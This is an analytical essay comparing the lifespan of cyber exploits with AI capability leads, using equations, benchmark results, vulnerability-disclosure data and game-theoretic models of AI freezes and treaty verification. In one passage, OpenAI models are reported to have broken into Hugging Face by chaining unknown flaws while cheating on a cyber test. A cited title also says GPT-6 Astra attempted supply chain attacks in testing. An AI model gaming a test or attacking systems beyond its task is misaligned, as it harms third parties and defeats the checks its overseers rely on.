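An exploit is often worth saving for an important occasion, but a model does not degrade with use, and using it brings the developer money and information about where it fails. The main drawback is that rivals can distill its answers. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a model's stealth (its chance of remaining useful if used) is almost as high as its persistence (its chance of remaining useful if not used), so under their formula it is best to use the model all the time.

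Disclosure has opposite long-term effects on exploits and AI models. Publishing an exploit gives it to everyone, but also prompts the vendor to write a fix that will stop it from working. Once a model's weights are published, everyone has the model for good, because there is no vendor to issue a fix.

No defender can issue an update that makes a rival's model worse at mathematics. Hacking is a partial exception, since a model good at exploiting flaws is less useful against software that has few of them. An AI developer can lose a capability outright, but mainly through its own decisions or its government's, such as when it withdraws a model or loses the chips to run it.

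A fading AI lead most resembles a depleted exploit stock when a rival independently makes the same discovery. By itself, this ends the first holder's monopoly but leaves its capability intact. However, an AI developer normally learns of a rival's discovery from a public release, while a state may never learn that someone else has the same exploit.

Rivals' progress is the main threat to an AI lead but has little effect on an exploit. A rival agency can double its stock of exploits without weakening anyone else's, as long as the new ones use different flaws.

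### A shrinking stock and two rising curves

Let N be the number of usable exploits that a state holds, p the number it adds each year and λ the yearly loss rate. The stock then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = p - \lambda N$$

and settles at N = p/λ. RAND's average life of 6.9 years makes λ about 0.145, so a state that adds 14.5 exploits a year can hold 100 indefinitely.

A frontier lead, L, is the difference between two capability curves. If the leader gains a points a year and the rival gains b, the lead after t years is

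$$L(t) = L(0) + (a - b)t$$

A single model stays at the level it had on release, so its edge over the rival, E, is

$$E(t) = L(0) - bt$$

The edge is gone after L(0)/b years, which is about seven months if the lead is 8 points and the rival gains 14 points a year. The formula for E doesn't include the leader's own pace, a, so the leader's speed doesn't affect when the rival will match today's best model. But if a equals b, the leader will have a newer model by then and still be 8 points ahead.

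| | Today | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of today's best model, in points | 8 | 1 | −6 | −20 |
| Leader's lead if both sides advance at the same pace | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exploit stock with no new production | 100 | 93 | 87 | 75 |
| Exploit stock with 14.5 new exploits a year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last few years look roughly like the first two rows, because individual models soon lost first place but closed models as a group kept their lead over open-weight ones.

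Whether a lead stays constant depends on how it is measured. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader's model always handles tasks about 2.4 times as long, but the difference in hours keeps growing.

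The equations also differ in what it takes to maintain a stock or a lead. A state has to replace the exploits it loses, and how many it loses depends on how fast outsiders find the flaws. An AI leader has to match its rival's pace. If both sides stopped work, the AI lead in points would stay the same, but both exploit stocks would keep shrinking.

A lasting AI lead therefore more closely resembles p, the capacity to produce exploits, than a stock of exploits. In the earlier example, one state has twenty exploits and no researchers, and the other has three exploits and a hundred researchers. If those researchers produce ten exploits a year and both states lose exploits at RAND's rate, the second state catches up after about a year and a half, when each has 16, and its stock eventually settles at 69.

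If two states lose exploits at the same rate λ, the ratio of their long-run stocks equals the ratio of their production rates, because λ cancels out. A state that produces twice as many exploits as its rival will eventually hold twice as many, whether each exploit lasts seven years or seven months.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, goes through 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Healey, Jervis and Nandrajog collected. They include some common claims that seem to conflict: cyber capabilities are transitory, states can rapidly regenerate them, and superiority is fleeting. The first two can be true without the third. If both sides lose exploits quickly and one side always replaces more of them, its superiority can last a long time.

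One limit on the analogy is that exploits have diminishing returns. A state with three working ways into a phone gains little from a fourth except a backup, so a lead in producing exploits stops mattering much once both sides have enough. There is no obvious point at which a lead in general AI ability would stop mattering in the same way.

### Four months against 6.9 years

RAND's 6.9 years is about 21 times the four-month average lag of open-weight models, but the two figures measure different events, so their ratio doesn't show how much faster AI advantages fade than cyber ones.

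The four-month AI lead ends when a rival reaches the same level, while the 6.9-year exploit lifetime ends when an outsider makes the flaw public. Another agency may have found the flaw long before that and kept quiet, and RAND's data can't show how often this happens. Exploits therefore stay exclusive for less than 6.9 years on average, by an unknown amount. A model also still works after a rival catches up, whereas an exploit soon stops working once the flaw is public, at least against careful targets.

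The ratio also depends on the figures used. It is 12 to 14 with the cyber lag of six to seven months, and about 8 with the ten months at the top of the range for private benchmarks. If AI has made discovery ten times as fast as in RAND's data, an exploit's average life would fall to eight months and the ratio to 2.

Even a precise ratio would compare one model with one exploit. How long a country or company stays ahead depends on a − b for AI models and on relative production for exploits. The benchmark indices give some idea of a − b, but there are no public data on how long any state has led in producing exploits.

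The ratio is more useful for comparing how quickly each advantage must be replaced. A state can maintain its exploit stock by replacing about a seventh of it each year, while an AI leader has to rebuild its whole advantage two or three times a year. If the leader stopped for a year while its rivals continued, it would probably lose first place.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general AI model that was unusually good at hacking and so combined the two kinds of advantage. Anthropic restricted it to defenders through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, which means giving selected organisations a capability before the public. The programme had about 50 initial partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*), and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in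 credits for using its models.

Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch's cyber index since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days later, was about three months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5). The trend would have reached the first model's level in about November 2026, but a competitor already above the trend could get there sooner, so the model's lead over rivals may be shorter than seven months.

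Like the index, Anthropic figures cited by the security firm Intel 471 show a large jump in exploit development. In those figures, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times under similar conditions.

Some early comparisons showed no lead for Mythos Preview. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on AISI's hardest tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, such results arose because some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and several of the tests were too easy to separate the best models.

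Reports of serious flaws rose sharply in the same months. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 large vendors and open-source projects, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux, published in CVE, the standard public register of vulnerabilities. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. A later analysis by Epoch AI (2026) found around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a single-month record of about 490 before the announcement.

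Counts for every organisation that reports to the register, from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), go further:

| Month in 2026 | High and critical flaws published | Relative to the 2025 monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1,905 | 1.2 times |
| March | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April | 2,561 | 1.6 |
| May | 3,247 | 2.0 |
| July | 5,421 | 3.3 |
| September | 7,748 | 4.7 |
| October | 8,492 | 5.2 |
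| November | 7,995 | 4.9 |

The increase began in March, before the announcement. Mythos Preview may still have contributed, because Anthropic and its partners were already using it by then. But most of the growth came after June, when several other strong models were available, so one model can't account for the whole rise. These are also publication dates, which may be weeks or months after discovery.

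### Better model or bigger budget?

Spending on the search for flaws rose while the models improved. Besides Anthropic's credits, OpenAI had its own programme for defenders, called Daybreak. Epoch AI therefore can't tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

Some direct evidence supports this. On CyberGym, a test built from historical flaws, the best models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 74% in February. AISLE, a security startup, claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because recognising a flaw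 in code that someone has singled out may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

The best-known objection comes from curl, a widely used library for transferring data. Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, but four were false positives and the other was a low-severity flaw. curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. In a later batch of 34 published reports, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

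curl is an extreme case, though. It is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. A much better model would also find little in code where little remains to be found, so the result says more about curl than about ordinary software. Partners with less thoroughly searched code were more impressed. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, although it found no new classes of flaw.

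Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in producing fewer false alarms and judging severity better. The model's skill at writing exploits probably helps, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. If Epoch AI is right, the lead is valuable to defenders because it saves people's time.

### How long the edge lasted

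Within weeks of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete AISI's 32-step network attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos 5, the successor Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better.

By late July, OpenAI had at least one stronger model that it had not released. Epoch AI describes an incident in which this model and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber test. They chained at least three previously unknown flaws in the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

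In August, OpenAI was preparing another model, GPT-6 Astra, and said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone. OpenAI delayed the release and gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

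Astra came out in September. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that it had a perfect score on ExploitBench and found exploitable zero-day flaws in browsers and operating systems on its own. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate averaged 59% on the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, about twice Mythos Preview's 29%. On real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular classes as hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top difficulty class.

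So Mythos Preview's lead over all rivals lasted five months at most, about two months less than the trend implied. Open-weight developers were further behind but also moved quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2, and used the same base model for both. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that every gain came from post-training, the later training that shapes what a finished base model can do. A follower can apparently gain a good deal of hacking skill without training a new base model.

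AISI's results of 1 December show how far the frontier had moved since April. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the test network, Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, the medians were 15.4 hours and $168.

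Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The results are therefore much better evidence of progress between models than of what would happen to a well-defended company. One Anthropic model had lost its edge by September, but AISI published no figures for Anthropic's newer models on this network, so the results don't show whether the company has lost its lead in cyber.

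### Whether the lead produced lasting repairs

Once a vendor has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, neither Mythos Preview nor GLM-5.3 can exploit that flaw, so the repair remains useful after rivals catch up. A developer with a short lead in hacking could therefore get a permanent benefit from it by helping defenders fix flaws before others can find them.

The best public record of such repairs covers open-source software, where Anthropic reports flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain each project. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, passed on the counts for May to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

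| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog of unfixed flaws tripled. Over these five months, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

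This comparison is somewhat unfair to the programme. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check, and some of these will be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. Outside firms had reviewed the other 1,862 reports. If all the known fixes came from that group, maintainers had fixed the flaws in a third of those reports.

VulnCheck's assessment is much harsher, counting only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the discrepancy to Anthropic's ledger, where 217 of the 629 repaired flaws are marked "fixed". The 37,966 findings are candidates, most of them unchecked, so their total is a poor denominator for a repair rate. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

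VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 registered flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers. This criticism is harder to assess, because a successful repair programme would produce the same result by fixing flaws before anyone exploits them.

The scarce resource is people's time. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2% as real, and Anthropic says this human review limits how many flaws it can report. A more capable model would lengthen the queue for review. Anthropic has since given more defenders access to its models, merging Glasswing with another programme into three tiers in October. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that repair was still the bottleneck.

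Large companies probably did better than volunteers. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. That number may be inflated, because Claude tends to overrate severity. In one analysis that KIberblick cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also fix some flaws in their own products without announcing them, so outsiders can't count all the repairs. The register gives a partial view, because vendors usually publish a flaw in their own product when they have a fix for it. The 21 organisations published about 4,000 serious flaws there in June and July.

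Defenders seem to have turned part of the lead into lasting repairs, at least several hundred in open-source projects and probably thousands at large vendors. It is unclear how many of these depended on Mythos Preview, given what earlier models could find. The repairs also left many flaws unfixed. After five months of searching, GPT-6 Astra could still find new ones in browsers and operating systems, products of the kind that partners such as Mozilla and Microsoft make.

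A fix does little for users who haven't installed it, and Anthropic warns that its count of fixes doesn't show how widely they have been installed. Until users install a fix, it may help attackers, as happened in Epoch AI's Firefox test of GLM-5.3. Once an open-weight model can turn fixes into exploits, defenders have less time to install each fix than they had in April.

The search also shows that different groups find the same flaws independently. The number of findings that Anthropic's ledger marks as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to more than 1,650 in early November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, although Anthropic may have recorded some flaws twice. VulnCheck also notes a clearer case, in which AISLE discovered an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it. If defenders keep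 finding the same flaws as one another, they are probably also finding some that states have been keeping secret.

If states lost exploits five times as fast, in line with the rise in the number of serious flaws published, the average exploit would last 17 months. A fivefold rise is probably too high, since many of those flaws are ones that no state held. At that rate, the stock of a state that adds 14.5 exploits a year would fall from 100 towards 20, and that of a rival that adds half as many would fall from 50 towards 10. The first state would still have twice as many exploits as its rival, but its margin would shrink from 50 to 10.

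To keep 100 exploits, the first state would have to produce about 72 a year. Few agencies could hire five times as many researchers, but attackers can use the same models as defenders to find flaws, and can also use them to write the exploits. A state's capacity to produce exploits would then depend partly on its access to the best models. A state without that access would lose exploits faster but replace them no faster than before.

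## How a short-lived lead changes the incentive to accept or evade limits

A leader whose advantage is fading could gain from a freeze, but it could also gain from refusing one and using the advantage while it lasts. Political scientists who study war call the second incentive the commitment problem.

### Why a declining side may act early

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight at all, since war is costly and some peaceful settlement would always leave both sides better off. One answer is that a rising state can't commit to today's terms, because it will be able to demand more later and nobody can force it to keep its promise. The declining state knows this and may fight while it is still strong to avoid having to accept a bad peace later. In Fearon's account, this can happen even if the declining state doesn't expect a later attack and each side understands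 the other's motives perfectly.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for bargaining to break down:

$$\delta M_1(t+1) - M_1(t) > B - [M_1(t) + M_2(t)]$$

Here B is the total value of what the two sides are dividing, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides could each secure by force, and δ is the value today of a gain worth 1 next year. The left side of the inequality measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two sides save by not fighting.

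Suppose the benefits are worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so B is 10. War destroys a tenth of the benefits. The declining side has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only 40% from next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10, or 6.3, to the declining side and 2.7 to the rising side. If the declining side waits, the rising side could secure 5.4 by force next year. The most the rising side can credibly offer is everything this year (worth 1) and 4.6 from next year on (worth 4.14 today). That total of 5.14 is less than 6.3, so the declining side fights. A permanent split of 68 to 32 would give the declining side 6.8 and the rising side 3.2, which is better than war for both, but the rising side would abandon it after a year.

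In Powell's condition, the shift is 2.16, which exceeds the saving from peace of 1. If the same loss of power came in three yearly steps of ten percentage points, the shift in the first year would be 0.54, which is less than the saving, so the two sides could avoid war. A fast decline is therefore more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

Powell's condition covers any wasteful way of locking in a gain. An AI leader could refuse all limits and race ahead, or break into as many foreign networks as possible while its hacking models are still the best. But the condition is about power, and index points are a poor measure of power. A leader with an 8-point lead has little reason to hurry if it can't use that lead to secure anything lasting.

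It is also unclear which side is declining. A leader that keeps renewing its lead, as closed developers have done so far, isn't getting weaker relative to its rival. The follower may be the declining side if it expects the leader to reach some decisive capability first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this case and identifies a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

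Limits on AI have an advantage over most peace terms because they restrict the source of the shift in power. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit its own new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. If a freeze holds, neither side gains new strength to misuse, so the remaining question is whether it will hold.

### Freeze, ceiling or pause

Unlike a freeze, an equal ceiling sets one maximum level for both sides. A pause is a freeze that ends on an agreed date. To compare them, suppose the leader has 160 points on a capability index and the follower 152. The leader gains one point a month, roughly the recent pace of the frontier. The follower gains either one point a month or one and a half. The table gives the leader's lead in points, with negative numbers where the follower is ahead:

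| | Same pace: after 12 months | Same pace: after 24 months | Faster follower: after 12 months | Faster follower: after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 8 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Freeze | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Equal ceiling at 166 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12-month pause | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

A leader facing a faster follower does best with a freeze and next best with a pause. It might even accept the equal ceiling, which ends its lead sooner but keeps the follower from overtaking it. The follower would rather have no agreement, at least if it can wait 16 months to take the lead. If it is impatient, it may prefer the ceiling, which brings it level in a little over nine months.

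If the leader and follower advance at the same pace, their preferences are weaker. The leader keeps its 8-point lead with or without a freeze, so signing one doesn't improve its position. The follower wants the ceiling because it has no other way to catch up.

None of these agreements can improve both sides' relative positions, because one side's gain is the other's loss. They need to offer both sides some other benefit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries in which this benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs. In Gan's example, an unrestrained race is worth 1.0 to each country and cooperation is worth 2.5. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the difference and lower costs for 0.6. Gan chose these values for illustration, and no evidence supports any particular figure.

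A leader's support for limits is hard to interpret, because limits may both reduce the risks it faces and protect its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has the top-ranked public model. Critics of such proposals have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

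### When talks take longer than the lead

If talks take T months, the lead that a freeze would preserve is

$$L - (b - a)T$$

where L is the lead when talks begin, b the follower's monthly gain and a the leader's. With the faster follower, an 8-point lead is gone after 16 months of talks. A freeze signed in month 20 would lock in a 2-point lead for the follower. The follower therefore benefits from slow talks, while the leader wants a quick signature or an interim halt.

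The leader could ask to freeze both sides at the levels they had when talks began. This would be hard to do because the follower would have to give up any models it had released since then, including those whose weights it had published.

Talks may outlast one model's lead, but that matters much less if the leader replaces the model in time, because the leader then still has a lead to preserve.

A leader that expects a big improvement soon also has a reason to stall. Suppose its next model, due in two months, will be 5 points better, while the follower's next release is five months away. Signing today would preserve an 8-point lead, and signing just after the leader's release would preserve a 13-point lead. Each side wants the cut-off just after its own release. Unreleased models make the cut-off harder to agree on, because a freeze based on public models would leave out any private ones.

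A country that is confident in its next model also loses less by pausing. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a research lead of a few months. If so, the United States could slow down and still have the means to stay ahead. It would also have little need for a freeze to protect its position, and would have to want one for other reasons, such as safety. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail, such as if China pools its computing power while American companies can't, or if export controls stop working.

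### Locking in a lead or using it first

In the earlier example, the leader's 8-point lead shrinks by half a point a month. Its advantage until the follower catches up adds up to 64 point-months (an average of 4 points for 16 months). A two-year freeze would preserve 192 point-months (8 points for 24 months). When a lead is short-lived, the leader therefore loses little by giving it up but can gain a lot by locking it in.

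The incentive to use the lead first depends on whether the leader can get something lasting from it. Suppose some one-time gain requires a lead of at least 5 points. Without an agreement, the leader has six months to take it. A freeze that both sides trust removes the deadline, because the lead will still be 8 points next year. The freeze makes the lead more persistent, which favours waiting in Axelrod and Iliev's model of cyber timing. The leader therefore has the strongest incentive to act during slow talks, or under a freeze it expects to collapse.

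A leader can use its lead without hurting a rival. It could spend its six months making lasting software repairs, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview. If it broke into foreign networks instead, the follower would have less reason to trust any later agreement.

A lead can also allow more caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which each team can improve its chances of finishing first by taking fewer precautions. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is

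$$s = \frac{\text{lead}}{\text{enmity}}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6, leaving a 40% chance of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. A leader that feels its rival getting closer cuts precautions to stay in front.

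The gains from racing are also largest for rivals that are close together or behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a formula for each side's chance of winning, in which a side that races accepts a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and the formula's uncertainty setting at 0.1, the chances are:

| | Both sides pause | This side races, the other pauses |
|---|---|---|
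| Leader with a clear lead | 88% | 97% |
| Either of two equals | 50% | 82% |
| Follower well behind | 12% | 38% |

A clear leader gains 9 percentage points from racing, compared with 26 for the follower and 32 for either of two equals. So a leader may be willing to restrain itself while its lead is large and change its mind as the lead shrinks.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible once the better of the two models is ahead of safety. If two tied companies both keep exactly to the pace of safety, they avoid the danger but give up some growth in profits. This pays both of them more than racing when

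$$\lambda > (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

where λ is the effective yearly risk from racing, g is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' maximum speed, and α − β is the growth in each company's profits when both advance at maximum speed. If that growth is 20% a year and safety moves at half the maximum speed, restraint pays when the risk is above 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh also construct an equilibrium in which a company with a lead stops at a chosen distance above safety while the other company keeps racing. The leader waits until safety or its rival catches up. Such a leader gives up part of its lead voluntarily, because a disaster would cost it everything.

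Restraint can fail even when it would benefit both companies. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so each company may race simply because it expects the other to.

These models seem to give opposite results on whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 face a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, and 67% if everyone knows. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a large lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other later. Publishing capabilities may therefore make an unrestrained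 race more dangerous and still be necessary for an agreement.

### What secret progress is worth

Under a freeze, a side that cheats gains at its hidden pace while the other stands still. The simplest case is a lead of 8 points and a hidden programme that gains one point a month:

| Undetected months | Lead if the follower cheats | Lead if the leader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 6 | 2 | 14 |
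| 9 | −1 | 17 |

Three months of cheating changes the lead by three points, whichever side cheats. If only the follower cheats, the leader loses three quarters of its lead in six months and all of it in eight. If only the leader cheats, there is no equally obvious threshold, but after nine months the follower would need 17 months at the old pace to reach the leader's level, up from eight.

How fast must detection be? Suppose the leader wants to have at least m points of its lead left when it resumes work, and needs r months after a discovery to do so. If the follower's hidden pace is h points a month, the leader has to detect the programme within

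$$D < \frac{L - m}{h} - r$$

months. With L at 8, m at 2, h at 1 and r at 2, the limit is four months. A hidden programme at half the normal pace extends it to ten months, so forcing a cheat to work slowly is worth a lot. For a follower watching the leader, the tolerable lead takes the place of the minimum one. If the follower can accept a lead of up to 12 points and also needs two months to respond, it has to detect cheating within two months.

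Benchmark scores can't reliably warn that someone is evading the limits, because several months of forbidden progress could fall within their margin of error. Anyone evading the limits also wouldn't submit their secret model for testing. Inspectors would have to watch the chips, data centres and researchers.

A high chance of detection needs intensive monitoring. To be 90% sure of finding a programme within four months, inspectors need a 44% chance of finding it in each month. Deterrence can take much less. In Gan's example, compliance is worth 2.5 to a country, successful cheating 3.2 and getting caught 1.0, because the other side resumes the race. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance q of timely detection satisfies

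$$q \times 1.0 + (1-q) \times 3.2 \leq 2.5$$

This requires q to be at least 32%, or about 9% a month over four months. A government may not want to rely on that figure, since a rival that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The required q also depends on the payoffs, and would rise to 70% if successful cheating were worth 6 instead of 3.2.

The leader may have more time than eight months, because part of a follower's normal progress comes from copying the leader, and a leader that has stopped offers less and less to copy. If the follower's own research adds o points a month and copying closes a share c of the remaining gap each month, Gan's formula for the time it needs to catch a halted leader is

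$$T = \frac{1}{c}\ln\left(1 + \frac{cL}{o}\right)$$

If the follower's own research adds 0.2 points a month and copying closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month, the follower still gains one point a month at first but takes 16 months to catch up instead of eight. Its secret progress totals 2.6 points after three months, 4.5 after six and 5.9 after nine.

The longer a freeze lasts, the less time the leader has to respond to cheating, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's main example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 if it started after two. The lead in points is the same on all three dates, so it doesn't show that the time to respond is shrinking. Monitoring then has to become more intensive, until it costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. This happens after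 18.9 months with Gan's illustrative values, after 10.9 months if a country needs two months to respond to discovered cheating, and after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

A lead fades faster when the two countries are more evenly matched. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and at the assumed cost neither country would sign an agreement. If a leader waits to negotiate until its rival has nearly caught up in computing power, there may therefore be no workable agreement left.

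An agreement can last longer if both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, which makes cooperation less risky and more valuable. In Gan's example, cooperation then lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. That is still far short of the five-year pause from 2035 that the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes for the United States and China.

Gan's dates illustrate a mechanism rather than forecast how long a treaty would last, and they depend on the assumption that overtaking a frozen leader is decisive in itself. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first if it resumes work after the planned 36 months. The follower therefore gains much less by cheating unless it can use its temporary lead while it lasts.

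### Why exploits are harder to limit

A treaty limiting each state to 50 secret exploits would need some way to count them. A state that showed its exploits to inspectors would reveal the flaws behind them, and the inspectors' government could then patch its own systems, tell the vendors or use the flaws itself. The inspectors still wouldn't know whether the state had left any exploits out. The state could instead lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of its list, which would commit it to the contents without revealing them, but this wouldn't show that the list was complete either.

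Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. In a simplified form that ignores discounting, the first requirement is

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \geq \lambda W - k$$

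Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting it if it hasn't yet succeeded. S is the reward a cheater would lose, W is the gain from successful arming, and k is the programme's cost.

If S is 2, W is 6, k is 0.05 and λ is 10%, monitoring must have at least a 19% chance of detecting cheating in each period. If the secret programme is twice as likely to succeed, the minimum rises to 47%. If any monitoring good enough to detect more than 30% of cheating would also expose the inspected state to attack, an agreement is possible with the slower weapon but not with the faster one. Coe and Vaynman find that without this security problem, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because monitoring could be as intrusive as necessary.

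Cyberweapons do badly on both requirements. Coe and Vaynman expect them to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships. A state could give up its declared exploits by reporting the flaws to vendors, then have its researchers build more.

An AI developer can declare much more than a cyber operator can without losing what it declares. Inspectors can test a model without receiving its weights, and the model works just as well afterwards. Large data centres are also easier to find than a few lines of exploit code. But a forbidden training run may look like ordinary commercial computing from outside, so inspectors may need access to what the machines are doing. That access is riskier where military or intelligence work runs in the same buildings.

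Inspection also threatens a leader more than a follower, because the leader has more methods worth copying. In the example with copying, if inspections double the share of the gap that the follower can close each month, from 10% to 20%, it catches a halted leader in 11 months instead of 16. The leader gets better warning of cheating but has less time to respond. Testing a model's hacking skill in front of foreign inspectors also reveals any new security flaws the model finds.

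### Sabotage threats and computing limits

One proposal relies on threats more than on inspections. Fudenberg and Koh say that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) outline how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Under such a threat, a follower needs only to notice a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it, even if it can't match the leader. A lead of a few months would then be worth less, because trying to extend it could provoke an attack.

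If the sabotage depends on secret exploits, the state threatening it can't prove that it has a way into the data centres without helping the owner to close it, and a routine update could remove the way in without either side knowing. A threat of physical attack is easier to demonstrate but much more likely to start a war. The threat of sabotage could also encourage the leader to hide its projects, which would make any agreement harder to monitor.

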